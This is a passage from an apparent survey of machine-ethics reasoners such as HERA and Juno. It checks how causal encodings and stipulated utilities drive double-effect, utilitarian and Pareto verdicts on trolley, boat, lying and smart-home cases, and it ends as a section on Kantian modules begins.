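The switch, footbridge and loop versions of the trolley problem show how much the choice of variables matters. In the footbridge case, pushing a heavy man off a bridge saves the five because his body stops the trolley. The loop case combines features of the other two. It has a switch and a sidetrack, but the sidetrack curves back to the five, so the trolley would still kill them if the body of the one person on the sidetrack did not stop it.

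The variable "act" stands for throwing the switch or pushing the man, and "five" for the death of the five. A modeller can describe what happens to the one person with a single variable, "killed", or with two, "hit" for the collision and "dead" for the resulting death. Deaths and survivals have the same utilities as in HERA's switch model, and the act and the collision have utility 0. The agent intends the act and the survival of the five. The equations and the double effect module's verdicts on acting, again worked out by hand, follow.

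| Case | One variable | Verdict | Two variables | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | killed := act; five := ¬act | P | hit := act; dead := hit; five := ¬act | P |
| Loop | killed := act; five := ¬act ∨ ¬killed | F | hit := act; dead := hit; five := ¬act ∨ ¬hit | P |
| Footbridge | killed := act; five := ¬killed | F | hit := act; dead := hit; five := ¬hit | P |

When the loop model uses one variable, "killed", for both the collision and the death, throwing the switch makes "killed" true and "five" false. Setting "killed" to false while the switch stays thrown makes "five" true, because nothing blocks the trolley. The killing is therefore a but-for cause of the rescue, and it has negative utility, so the module forbids the act. When the model uses two variables, "hit" and "dead", the only consequence with negative utility is "dead". Setting "dead" to false leaves "hit" true, so the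 body still stops the trolley and the five still live. The collision is a means to the rescue, but its utility is 0. The module therefore finds no harmful means, and since the balance of utility is 4, it permits the act.

The two models of each case are equivalent encodings, since they make the same facts true under every option. The utilitarian module assigns 4 to acting and −4 to refraining in all six models. The utilitarian and double-effect verdicts on the loop and the footbridge differ when the models use one variable but agree when they use two.

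Some equivalent encodings are mistakes. If a modeller writes five := ¬act for the footbridge, the facts under each option stay the same, but the equation implies that pushing the man saves the five even if the trolley misses him. The module then permits the push whichever variables describe his death. A modeller can catch this error by supposing that the agent acts but the harm does not happen, and checking whether the equations still give a believable result. Foot uses a similar thought experiment. If the man on the narrow track escapes the tram by finding a foothold on the tunnel wall, the driver would not then get out and kill him. By contrast, a judge who frames an innocent man to calm a riot needs him dead, and must find another way to kill him if hanging him proves difficult.

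This check does not help with the variables "hit" and "dead". Every equation in the two-variable footbridge model is true, because a heavy body on the track stops the trolley whether or not the person survives.

The P for the ordinary switch case is also open to dispute, even though both encodings produce it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders of an absolute version of double effect, including Elizabeth Anscombe, deny that the doctrine permits anyone to divert the trolley. They hold that showing a death is a side effect removes one objection to the act but doesn't justify it.

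### The closeness problem

Philosophers debated this difficulty over an operation in which a surgeon crushes a child's skull to save the mother in labour, long before anyone expressed it in Boolean variables. Defenders of double effect said that the surgeon directly intends the death. H. L. A. Hart objected that the death itself does nothing to save the mother, so it should count as merely foreseen.

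Foot thinks this reading would make nonsense of the doctrine. She describes potholers trapped in a flooding cave by a fat man stuck in its mouth. They have a stick of dynamite, and might argue that they don't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot expects supporters of the doctrine to reject this excuse, but to have trouble saying how close a harm must be to what someone is aiming at before it counts as part of the aim. She leaves that question open.

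The two-variable encoding expresses the potholers' excuse as equations, and the same method works for any consequence with negative utility. A modeller can reset the consequence's utilities to zero and add a new variable that copies it and carries the old utilities. Nothing in the model depends on the new variable, so it cannot be a but-for cause of anything good and can never make condition 4 fail. The total utilities stay the same, so the utilitarian module's verdict does too.

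In the lying case, this gives Mr. Smith's false belief a utility of 0 and adds a variable for the wrong of deceiving him, with utility −1. By hand calculation, the balance is −1 + 5 = 4, and the double effect module now permits the lie. The table's main disagreement depends on this modelling choice, because the lying case was the only one of HERA's three dilemmas with no option that every module permits. A modeller who wants to keep the prohibition can instead give the lie itself a negative utility, as Lindner and colleagues also describe, but condition 1 then forbids the lie regardless of the causal structure.

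*Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) states the philosophical version of this result. If agents intend as means only what they believe to be minimally necessary for their ends, described as precisely as possible, the traditional doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive". One could accept that conclusion and say that double effect never explained why pushing the man is wrong, but few people who build a double effect module want one this permissive.

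Another reply keeps the traditional verdicts by treating a harm as intended when it is close enough to the means. In a causal model, this means representing two events with one variable when they are too close to separate. Delaney, in *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, calls the felt closeness between parts of a plan difficult or even impossible to state precisely, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear solution to this problem. A modeller can still adopt a rule, such as merging two events when the first cannot realistically occur without the second. This rule would merge blowing a man to pieces with killing him, but probably not throwing him into the sea with drowning him. When reading a verdict table, it matters that the modeller fixed the rule before seeing the verdicts and applied it to every case.

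#### Quinn's reformulation

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, changes the doctrine so that closeness matters less. His version counts against any choice in which the agent intends to affect someone and thereby harms them, whether or not the agent intends the harm. He argues that such choices are hard to justify because they presume that the victim is available for the agent's purposes. In what he calls harmful direct agency, the agent involves the victims in something because their involvement is useful, even if the harm is not.

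This could be written as a rule for HERA that rejects an action if something that happens to a person is a but-for cause of a good consequence and either is a harm to that person or causes one. In both encodings of the footbridge and the loop, the rule rejects the act because the trolley's collision with the one person saves the five and harms him. In the switch case, the collision saves nobody, so the rule does not apply. The rule also rejects the lie in the rewritten lying case, because the false belief is useful and wrongs the person who holds it. The rule and these results were worked out by hand from Quinn's definition. HERA would need extra information to apply the rule because its models, as Lindner and colleagues acknowledge, don't explicitly represent the agents affected. Juno's Kantian module already uses a record of who is affected by what, which could supply that information.

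Quinn holds that direct agency needs a larger benefit to justify it than indirect agency does, so a faithful module would raise the threshold in condition 5 rather than return F automatically. His reformulation also complicates heroic shielding, one of the doctrine's stock examples. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade uses his own body as a shield, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this looks like direct agency too. If the act is permissible, the explanation can't be that his death is a mere side effect. McMahan also criticises Quinn's reformulation, so a module built on it encodes one contested revision of double effect.

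### The smart home that would not evacuate

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) reuses the example of Dennis's smart home, which kept everyone inside during a fire, but with a different obstacle. It is dark, and people need light to get out. The house can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both, or do neither. Safety is again worth 10, and having the lights on is worth −1 because it uses electricity.

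Doing both gives a total utility of 9, but Juno's double effect module still forbids it. If the lights are off, nobody can see to leave, so nobody is safe. Having the lights on is therefore a but-for cause of the rescue, and because it has negative utility, the module treats a small electricity cost as a harmful means to saving the household.

Dennis and Fisher say that they had not fully grasped the conditions when they built the model, and that many other people would have missed the problem. They use the case to argue that a program can be incorrect even if its stakeholders have approved an explicit model of their values. But the model they print has other faults, which they don't discuss. The following table shows the results of checking each condition by hand, assuming that every unlisted utility is 0.

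| Condition | Lights only | Evacuate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | pass | pass | pass |
| No intended harm | fail | pass | fail |
| An intended good | fail | fail | fail |
| No harmful means | pass | pass | fail |
| A positive balance | fail (−1) | fail (0) | pass (9) |

The model lists "lights on" as an intended consequence of turning on the lights, and "lights on" has utility −1, so the house intends a harm. The only intended consequence of evacuating is that people leave, which has no listed utility. People's safety is worth 10, but the house does not intend it. On this reading, the house wouldn't evacuate in broad daylight either, because it would have no intended good. Dennis and Fisher call the model simplified, so their original may have contained the missing value. (The table follows the conditions as they describe them in words. Two of the printed formulas are stricter: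 one requires every intended consequence to have a positive utility, and another forbids a harm from causing even a neutral consequence.)

Juno's developers could not agree on how to fix the case. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards modelling resource consumption as a separate consequence of the lights being on. "Lights on" would then have utility 0 and "resources used" −1, and the escape would not depend on the resources. By hand calculation, this removes both the intended harm and the harmful means. The case still needs an intended good, which the modeller can supply by listing safety as a goal of the evacuation. With both changes, the module permits turning on the lights and evacuating.

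The repair is sensible for electricity, but the same operation made it permissible to push a man off a bridge, and any bad effect can be moved downstream in this way. A modeller who adopts the repair therefore needs a reason that applies to lights and not to people. Under the traditional doctrine, the reason is that using electricity isn't a grave harm. Under Quinn's version, it is that the house uses the lights and not a person. Neither reason appears in the equations. If the gravity of the harm is the deciding factor, the lying case should be re-examined, because HERA gives the false belief the same utility of −1 that Juno gives to the lights.

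### A death that would have happened anyway

In the boat case, the biggest man drowns whether or not the crew throw him overboard, so the but-for test finds that the throw did not cause his death. The test gives this result whenever something else would have been enough to produce the harm without the act, which lawyers and philosophers call overdetermination. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two forms. In pre-emptive causation, the act produces the harm before the other factor can, as in the boat. In duplicative causation, both factors produce it together. The paper's own definition formalises Richard Wright's NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. Throwing the man into the sea is enough to drown him, so by this standard the crew cause his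 death. Halpern's later definitions, which HERA leaves out, allow the tester to hold other variables at their actual values. If the ship stays afloat, as it actually did, and the crew don't throw the man, he lives, so the throw is a cause under those definitions too. Both applications to the boat are hand calculations.

Lindner and colleagues use the missing causal link between the throw and the man's death to explain why throwing him does not break the ban on harmful means. But that ban concerns whether his death causes the rescue, and in their equations it does not. Setting his death to false leaves the ship afloat and the other three alive, because the lighter boat saves them. The module would therefore permit the throw even if it counted as killing him. Counting his death would change only the balance, from 3 to 2. The agreement between utilitarianism and double effect in this case therefore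 depends less on the but-for test than it first appears.

The definition of causation would matter if the boat held only the big man and one other person, whose survival would count as +1. If the man's death is not counted as an effect of the throw, as under the but-for test, the balance is 1 and the module permits the throw. If his death is counted, the balance is 0 and the module forbids the throw, even though it would save one person instead of none. Foot thinks that saving someone is reasonable when the victim would die in any case, because the two people's interests do not conflict. She considers it a serious objection to an absolute ban on directly intended killing that the ban would apply even here. The but-for test leads the module to permit the throw, as Foot would, but does not represent the absence of conflict between the two people's interests.

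The same but-for test does badly when several agents cause a harm together. Sarmiento and colleagues describe two factories on a lake, one making connected speakers and the other life-saving medicines. Both start production at the same moment, and discharge from either is enough to leave a village downstream without drinking water. Because the village would still lose its water if only one factory were turned off, the but-for test counts neither as a cause. If each factory ran HERA's double effect module and gave its own production a positive utility, each module would omit the loss of water when weighing good effects against bad, and would permit production. Sarmiento and colleagues' definition counts both factories as causes.

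The boat verdict can still change for a different reason. Suppose a modeller uses separate variables for two ways the big man can die. "Thrown out and drowns" is true exactly when the crew throw him, and "goes down with the ship" is true exactly when the ship sinks. The ship sinks unless he is thrown out and drowns. Each death has utility −1, its absence has utility 0, and the other values stay the same. The utilitarian totals remain 2 for throwing and −4 for refraining. But "thrown out and drowns" is now a but-for cause of the others' survival, so the double effect module forbids the throw. The Pareto module, which previously permitted only the throw, now permits both options because throwing him brings about a bad consequence that refraining does not. These are hand calculations. This is the closeness problem again, because "thrown out and drowns" combines leaving the boat with drowning.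 The double effect module returns to its original verdict if his fall into the water has its own variable and the ship's fate depends on that variable instead.

### Other tests for a harmful means

The planning version judges whole sequences of actions and uses deletion instead of HERA's interventions. A fact is a means to a goal if deleting it from the effects of some of the plan's actions makes the goal fail. The tester has to try different combinations of actions. For example, suppose a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle to make an object visible. If the tester deletes light from the effects of only one action, the object stays visible, so the tester must delete it from both to show that light is a means. Deciding whether a plan avoids harmful means is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every plan.

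In this version, the ban is called the do-no-instrumental-harm principle. It allows harm as a side effect but not as a means to the agent's goals. It can serve as a separate module or as the fourth condition of double effect. A stricter do-no-harm principle forbids any harm that the agent could have avoided by leaving out part of the plan. In the switch case, do-no-harm forbids throwing the switch, while do-no-instrumental-harm permits it.

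In the planning paper, Lindner and colleagues construct a case where do-no-instrumental-harm is stricter than do-no-harm, although one would expect it always to be more lenient. An action has two effects, one of them harmful. A later event achieves the goal only if both effects are present or both are absent, and it brings about the harm in any case. Leaving out the action wouldn't avoid the harm, so do-no-harm permits the action. Deleting only the harmful effect would defeat the goal, so the harm is a means and do-no-instrumental-harm forbids the action. Whether a harm is inevitable and whether it serves the goal therefore have to be checked separately.

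The planning version also has the closeness problem. Its footbridge model uses one fact, "dead on track", for both the man's position and his death. Without that fact, he stays on the bridge and the trolley kills the five, so his death counts as a means. If the modeller gives position and death separate variables and makes pushing neutral instead of bad, his death is no longer a means and the planning version permits the push. This is a hand calculation from the published rules.

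Govindarajulu and Bringsjord get a different result using a modal calculus, a logic with operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. To test whether an effect is a means, they remove all the people and objects involved in it, instead of removing facts. If the good result would still occur, the effect counts as a side effect. Their footbridge model already has separate entries for the man's position and his death, and it does not forbid pushing as such. The push still fails their test because removing the man who dies also removes the body that stops the trolley.

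The next table shows the result of each test in the three cases, assuming a neutral act and separate variables for the collision and the death. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report their own results for the switch and the footbridge. The other results are hand calculations. An F in the row for Quinn's rule means the rule counts against the act, though other considerations could still outweigh it.

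| Test | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERA: set the death to false | P | P | P |
| Planning version: delete the death | P | P | P |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord: remove the person who dies | P | F | F |
| Quinn's rule: check how the victim is useful | P | F | F |

Removing people creates a separate problem when the same person suffers the harm and receives the benefit. Suppose a drug makes a patient sick for a day and then cures her. Removing the patient also removes the cure, so the sickness counts as a means to the cure even if it contributes nothing to it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that their definition is far from perfect and becomes unintuitive when two effects involve the same objects.

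*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) presents a later version that allows a harmful means if the agent knows that the harm falls only on itself. This covers the case of the soldier and the grenade. It would also remove the objection from Bonnemains and colleagues' module to a drone blocking a missile, if the drone's own destruction is the only harm.

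#### Triple effect

None of the four tests permits the loop while forbidding the footbridge, though many people judge the cases that way. Frances Kamm proposed a doctrine of triple effect for acts that most philosophers permit even though a harm serves as a means. According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, the doctrine allows such acts if the agent does not intend the harm. They treat it as a weaker doctrine, contained in their version of double effect, that omits the separate ban on harmful means.

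On their models, however, dropping that ban would also permit pushing the man in the footbridge case, because the push violates no other condition that they test. To separate the cases, a modeller would have to include the collision in the pusher's intentions but not in those of the bystander in the loop case. The collision would also need a negative utility, so the modeller would again have to choose between one variable and two.

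That relies heavily on a list that somebody writes by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Joshua Knobe's finding that people are more likely to describe a result as intentional when they disapprove of it. In the encyclopedia's example, someone diverts a trolley to spare a rare wildflower and kills a workman. Many readers may feel this person intended the death, yet say a bystander who diverts the trolley to save five people only foresaw the death. A modeller with the same habit would enter the moral verdict as a fact about intention, and the module would then return it as a conclusion.

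#### Causality in answer set programming

Several programs use answer set programming to represent double effect. In an early example from 2015, Berreby and colleagues identified causes from the form of the rules, without checking what would have happened otherwise. Sarmiento and colleagues use the NESS test instead. They criticise programs that encode a death as a direct effect of pulling the lever, which makes pulling it look like shooting someone. They also criticise programs that compare the world before and after an action and attribute every change to the agent. If a gunman shot the person on the sidetrack before the trolley arrived, such a program would attribute the death to the bystander who pulled the lever.

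Under the but-for test, the bystander is not a cause of the death. But if the model has a single equation for the death, the gunman is not a cause either, since the trolley would have killed the victim anyway. Sarmiento and colleagues instead model the events step by step, so that the lever moves the trolley and the trolley's path determines what happens to people. This describes the agent's action better, but it also makes the collision and the death separate events in the causal chain. A module that tests only whether the death was useful would therefore permit pushing the man off the bridge.

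## Checking whether the stipulated numbers decide the verdict

Unlike a double effect verdict, a utilitarian one depends on the stipulated utilities and not on how the modeller writes the causal equations. HERA's utilitarian module permits an option w when

U(w) ≥ U(w′) for every available option w′.

U(w) is the sum of the utilities of the consequences under w. Each consequence variable c contributes u(c) if c is true and u(¬c) if c is false.

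Before the module can run, the modeller has to supply a list of options, a list of consequences, and a number for each consequence and another for its absence. Choosing these numbers requires a theory of what is good. Lindner and colleagues say that the utilitarian principle presupposes such a theory, but the software accepts any whole numbers. Results below without a named source are hand calculations from the published definitions.

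The sum includes the values assigned to consequences but not those assigned to actions. If the modeller moves the −1 in the lying case from the false belief to the lie itself, the total for lying rises from 4 to 5, and no penalty on the lie could make the utilitarian module forbid it. This fits a theory in which only consequences matter, but it may surprise a modeller who enters −1000 for lying.

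### Break-even points

In the switch case, throwing the switch scores 4 and refraining scores −4. The comparison depends only on the gap between the two values of each variable. The gap is 2 for the one person (from −1 to +1) and 10 for the five, so each life is worth two points, and throwing the switch wins by 8 because it saves a net four lives. A modeller could reverse the verdict only by making the one person's gap larger than 10, which means counting one life for more than five. Classic utilitarianism rules this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists equal consideration among the theory's claims, meaning that a benefit to one person matters as much as a similar benefit to anyone else.

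In the lying case, nothing comparable fixes the numbers. Lying scores −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining scores −5. If the false belief scores −b instead of −1, lying scores 5 − b. The module requires the lie when b is below 10, permits both options when b is 10, and forbids the lie when b is above 10. Utilitarian texts give no ratio for weighing false beliefs against health, so neither b = 1 nor b = 11 follows from the theory.

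The numbers also can't be compared across cases. The gap between health and ill health for Mr. Smith is 10 points, the same as the gap for five lives in the switch case, but presumably nobody at HERA thinks his exercise programme is as valuable as saving five lives.

In the boat case, the biggest man dies under both options, so the value of his life cancels out and no number for it can change the utilitarian verdict. The same is true of the passengers in a case where the military can shoot down a hijacked airplane before it hits a populated area. Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, give this case the same equations as the boat case and require that the passengers' deaths be less bad than the deaths on the ground. The utilitarian module doesn't need that condition, because the passengers die either way.

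### Where zero lies

Kuhnert and colleagues mention that a modeller could give survival a utility of 0, since surviving does not improve the condition of people who are already alive. They say their findings don't depend on this choice. That is right for the two modules they use, the utilitarian and the Pareto module, but not for double effect.

With the utility of survival set to 0, throwing the switch scores −1 and refraining scores −5, so the utilitarian module still requires throwing it. The double effect module now forbids it because the survival of the five has no positive utility, so a bystander who intends to save them intends nothing good. The effects of the act also add up to −1, and the module requires a positive balance.

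The two modules respond differently because the utilitarian module uses the differences between values and the double effect module uses their signs. The new scale is the published one with 5 subtracted from both values for the five, 1 subtracted from both values for the one, and every result halved. The subtractions lower every total by 6, and halving keeps the totals in the same order, so the utilitarian ranking cannot change. But the subtractions turn a good effect into a neutral one, and three of the five double effect conditions refer to good effects or a positive sum.

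The next table extends the comparison to the footbridge, modelled with the single variable "killed", and to the emergency brake, which stops the trolley without hurting anyone. The last row assigns zero to death instead of to survival.

| Utilities | Utilitarian totals, throw and refrain | Double effect: throw switch | Double effect: push man | Double effect: pull brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths −1 and −5, survivals 0 | −1 and −5 | F | F | F |
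| Deaths −1 and −5, survivals +1 and +5 | 4 and −4 | P | F | P |
| Deaths 0, survivals +1 and +5 | 5 and 1 | P | P | P |

Only the middle row gives the verdicts that people usually associate with the doctrine of double effect. In the top row, the module forbids a rescue that harms nobody, although saving a life is a good effect under the doctrine whatever number the modeller gives to being alive. In the bottom row, it permits pushing the man, because his death no longer counts as a harm. No defender of the doctrine holds either view, so both verdicts are artifacts of the stipulated numbers.

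A module could avoid the problem by comparing the total if the act is performed to the total if it is not. Throwing the switch then scores higher on every scale, by 8 points on the published one and by 4 on each of the others.

The Pareto module also uses signs, but it gives the same verdicts in the switch and boat cases on all three scales. Its verdict in the boat case does depend on how it classifies a utility of exactly 0. Kuhnert and colleagues' definition counts a consequence as bad if its utility is zero or less. Read literally, this makes the boat staying afloat a bad consequence, since it has no listed utility, and throwing the man would then no longer dominate refraining. Their worked example treats only his death as bad, so including zero in the definition is probably a mistake.

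### Varying the numbers

A reader who has the scenario model can test a verdict by changing the numbers in five ways.

1. Scale: multiply every utility by the same positive number. HERA's three modules keep their verdicts. A module with a fixed threshold, such as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's, may not.
2. Zero point: add a constant to both values of a variable. The utilitarian verdict cannot change, but the others can.
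3. Relative size: change one number until a verdict flips, and write down where that happens.
4. Grouping: split a variable that covers several people, or merge variables, and run the modules again.
5. Omissions: add side effects and options that the story allows but the model leaves out.

For relative size, it is useful to report a range. The following table shows how far a single number can move, with the rest of the model fixed, before each module's published verdicts change. Costs are written as positive numbers, so a death with utility −1 has a cost of 1.

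| Number varied | Published value | Utilitarian | Double effect | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch: cost of the one death | 1 | below 9 | below 5 | any cost |
| Switch: value of the five surviving | 5 | above −3 | above 1 | any value |
| Boat: cost of the biggest man's death | 1 | any cost | any cost | any cost |
| Lying: cost of the false belief | 1 | below 10 | above 0 | above 0 |

Suppose a modeller gives the one death in the switch case a value of −7 but leaves the same person's survival at +1. The utilitarian module then requires throwing the switch, and the double effect module forbids it. This disagreement arises because the modeller changed one value without the other, although it looks like a familiar philosophical clash. If the two values are kept equal in magnitude, both modules change their verdicts at 5 and the disagreement disappears.

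#### Grouping and omissions

Splitting the death of the five into five deaths of −1 each changes nothing in the switch case, but merging people with opposing interests does make a difference. If a modeller replaces the two deaths with one consequence, "the trolley changes track", worth 4 if it happens and −4 if it doesn't, the utilitarian totals stay the same. The Pareto module, however, used to permit both options and now forbids refraining, because the one person's loss is no longer represented separately from the gain to the five. Similarly, if "the man stops the trolley" is worth 4 in the footbridge case, double effect permits the push. A model therefore needs at least one variable for each person or group whose interests can conflict with someone else's.

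The opposite error is to count one benefit twice. In the lying case, exercise matters because it produces health. If the modeller assigns +5 to both exercise and health and −5 to the absence of each, the break-even disutility of the false belief rises from 10 to 20.

An omitted side effect can reverse the utilitarian verdict only if it is larger than the margin. Lying wins by 9 points, so if Mr. Smith later discovers the lie and stops trusting his carers, that loss would have to exceed 9 points to make lying wrong. An omitted option can reverse the verdict with a much smaller disutility. If the robot could motivate him just as well by exercising with him, that option would score 5 and lying 4, and any disutility assigned to a false belief would be enough to make the lie wrong.

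In the version of these modules for planning systems, even an unrelated fact can change a verdict, because Lindner and colleagues compute the double effect balance from everything true in the final state, whether or not the plan caused it. Their switch model has a balance of 4. If the modeller adds a patient who has died in a distant hospital, with utility −5, the balance falls to −1 and double effect forbids pulling the lever. The utilitarian verdict stays the same, because the death lowers the total for every plan by the same amount.

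### Which utilitarianism the numbers encode

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates classic utilitarianism into eleven claims and notes that most pairs are logically independent. A utilitarian module encodes a position on many of these claims, often in its numbers and without any comment in the code.

#### Hedonist or pluralist

Classic utilitarians were hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. On that view, a false belief that hurts nobody would have a utility of 0. HERA's value of −1 belongs to a pluralist theory, on which things besides pleasure and pain can be good or bad in themselves. Lindner and colleagues defend this value by noting that some consequentialists think lying is wrong because false beliefs are bad, and the encyclopedia describes the same view.

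If the false belief is worth 0, the double effect module permits the lie, since the plan no longer contains a harm. The Pareto module now forbids refraining. All three modules then permit the lie, so they no longer disagree about it. A hedonist might still count Mr. Smith's distress at the thought of his robot in the junkyard as a harm. If that distress is what gets him to exercise, it is a harmful means and the double effect module forbids the lie again. If it is a by-product smaller than the health benefit, the lie remains permissible.

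The planning version also departs from hedonism because it calculates a plan's utility from its final state, so a pain that ends before the plan does has no effect on the plan's utility. Lindner and colleagues leave the modeller to carry such facts forward, for instance with a variable that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true.

Pluralists can also hold that a killing is worse than a death. The encyclopedia describes this as a way for consequentialists to avoid approving of a surgeon who kills one patient to give that patient's organs to five others. In the switch case, the utilitarian module would reject throwing the switch only if the extra penalty for killing exceeded 8 points, the equivalent of four lives.

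#### Acts or rules

Kuhnert and colleagues state that the module is act-utilitarian, so it evaluates the consequences of this one lie to Mr. Smith. A rule utilitarian would ask what happens if care robots generally lie to patients for their own good. HERA's model of the lying case can't answer that question, because it has no variables for the effects of the practice and its options are acts instead of rules.

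#### Actual or expected value

HERA's variables are true or false, so each option has exactly one outcome. The lie always works, and Mr. Smith never exercises without it. Suppose instead that he exercises with probability p if the robot lies and with probability q if it doesn't. The expected total is 10p − 5 − b for lying and 10q − 5 for refraining, so lying is better only while

b < 10(p − q).

HERA's equations amount to p = 1 and q = 0, which gives the break-even cost of 10. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.5, the break-even cost falls to 1, the cost that HERA assigns, so a module using expected value would permit both options. The published verdict thus depends more on the assumption of certainty than on the choice of −1. A rule utilitarian could also use the formula to reject the lie without changing any utilities. If robots often lied in this way, patients would stop believing them, p would fall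 towards q, and only the cost of the false belief would remain.

Some utilitarians judge acts by what actually happens. In the encyclopedia's example, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes and kills the teenager. Her act was wrong but blameless on this actual-value view, and right on the expected-value view. A scenario model with one outcome per option can represent either view, depending on whether its equations describe what will happen or what the agent has reason to expect, so the modeller needs to state which.

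HERA's measure of belief in permissibility doesn't use expected value either. In the cake-or-death example, praise for a cake leaves the utilitarian figure for baking unchanged, and Lindner and colleagues predict that utilitarians will find this observation less informative. But a utilitarian who maximises expected value would find it informative. Baking and killing both start with an expected utility of 0. After the praise, baking rises to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and killing stays at 0, so the praise alone is enough for this utilitarian to choose baking. The prediction follows from HERA's measure, which ignores how much better one act is than another.

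### When the module cannot search every option

The utilitarian module compares an option with every alternative, which is trivial when there are only two options. In the planning version, the alternatives are all the states the agent could reach by any sequence of actions, and 30 true-or-false variables can produce about a billion states.

Lindner and colleagues worked out how hard it is to check a given plan under each principle. In a co-NP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A PSPACE problem can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but it may take an enormous amount of time. "Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class. The Asimovian principle in the table, named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, forbids a plan that leaves in place any harm another plan would have prevented.

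| Principle | What would show that the plan is impermissible | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | An intrinsically bad action in the plan | Polynomial time |
| Do-no-harm | Actions whose omission would avoid a harm | co-NP-complete |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Harmful effects whose removal would defeat a goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | The same, or failure of one of four quick tests | co-NP-complete |
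| Asimovian | Another plan that avoids one of the harms | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarian | Another plan that ends in a better state | PSPACE-complete |

The proof for utilitarianism turns any planning problem, however hard, into a moral one by adding two goods, each worth 1. The agent can get the first at once, but the second only after solving the original problem. A plan that takes just the first good scores 1. It is permissible only if no plan scores 2, so deciding whether it is permissible means deciding whether the original problem has a solution.

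*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), a survey of such results, treats them as a trade-off between finding the best option and finding an answer at all. In a verdict table, a utilitarian F is certain once the search finds a better plan. If the search stops early without finding one, the module returns a P that a longer run could still turn into an F. A utilitarian P from a large planning problem should therefore come with a statement of whether the search was exhaustive. The complexity results describe the worst case, and the small models in HERA's published examples don't pose this difficulty.

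Critics have long complained that nobody can calculate all the consequences of an act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most utilitarians reply that maximising utility is the standard for whether an act is right and need not be the method people use to decide. A module's incomplete search of the consequences is therefore no objection to the theory, but it can make the module's verdict wrong by the theory's standard.

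### Do numbers settle moral conflicts in advance?

Recent criticism of stipulated numbers comes mostly from work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes a robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. Someone is drowning, and if the robot rushes to the rescue, it may push another person off the bridge into the water. A robot trained with a penalty for pushing people and a reward for saving them will do whatever has the higher expected score. Dargasz objects that the programmer has implicitly resolved the conflict by choosing the rewards, and that the approach assumes a consequentialist framework.

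*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) adds that a single reward hides the trade-offs between values. Moral objectives typically lack a common scale, so the result depends on how the programmer scales each one. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) argues that moral reasons come in different kinds and should not be treated merely as numbers that can always be added up. For example, smoking a cigarette is good in that it gives pleasure and bad in that it harms health, but a single reward for smoking can represent only one of these respects.

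This objection applies less to HERA than to a trained robot. HERA keeps a separate number for each consequence, so a reader can see which consequences the module weighs against each other and can rerun it with other values in seconds, while the same test on a trained robot may require new training. But HERA's utilitarian module still adds the numbers up, and the lying case shows that the sum can settle a conflict between honesty and health that the theory leaves open.

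One reply is to learn the numbers from people's behaviour. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a program by Noothigattu and colleagues that inferred rewards from demonstrations of Pac-Man in which the player avoids eating the ghosts. The inferred rewards mixed the value of scoring points with the penalty for eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik therefore see no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral.

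Another reply is to keep a separate reward for each value and have the program look for policies that no other policy beats on every value, much as HERA's Pareto module looks for undominated options. Ghasemi and Crowley favour this approach because it keeps the conflict visible, but acknowledge that the values alone do not determine which of the remaining policies to use. They also ask whether reinforcement learning can ultimately avoid turning all ethical guidance back into a single number.

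Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, whose work Knoks and Slavkovik also assess, rank the values instead. Their agent maximises the most important value first and then the second, so it needs no exchange rate between them. Knoks and Slavkovik consider this an improvement, but object that the ranking is the same in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations the promise might matter more than the welfare at stake. A ranking would also decide the lying case in advance. If health ranks above true belief, the break-even cost rises from 10 to infinity, and the robot should lie however bad the false belief is. If true belief ranks first, the break-even cost falls to zero, and the robot should never lie, however ill Mr. Smith becomes.

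Dargasz proposes an agent that reasons from moral facts to obligations and uses priorities when it cannot fulfil them all. A human or a group of stakeholders corrects the agent when it overlooks a reason or gets a priority wrong. This makes the way the agent resolves conflicts explicit and open to revision. But Dargasz observes that intuitions about the bridge change with the chance of pushing the person in, the severity of the harm and the chance of a successful rescue. Unlike a priority that ignores context, expected utilities can reflect those changes, provided that someone can justify the numbers.

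## Checking a Kantian verdict against the readings of Kant

Kant stated his supreme moral principle, the categorical imperative, in several formulas, and programmers have encoded two of them. A row labelled "Kantian" may use either one, and each has several readings that can give different verdicts on the same case. Results below without a named source are hand calculations from the published definitions.

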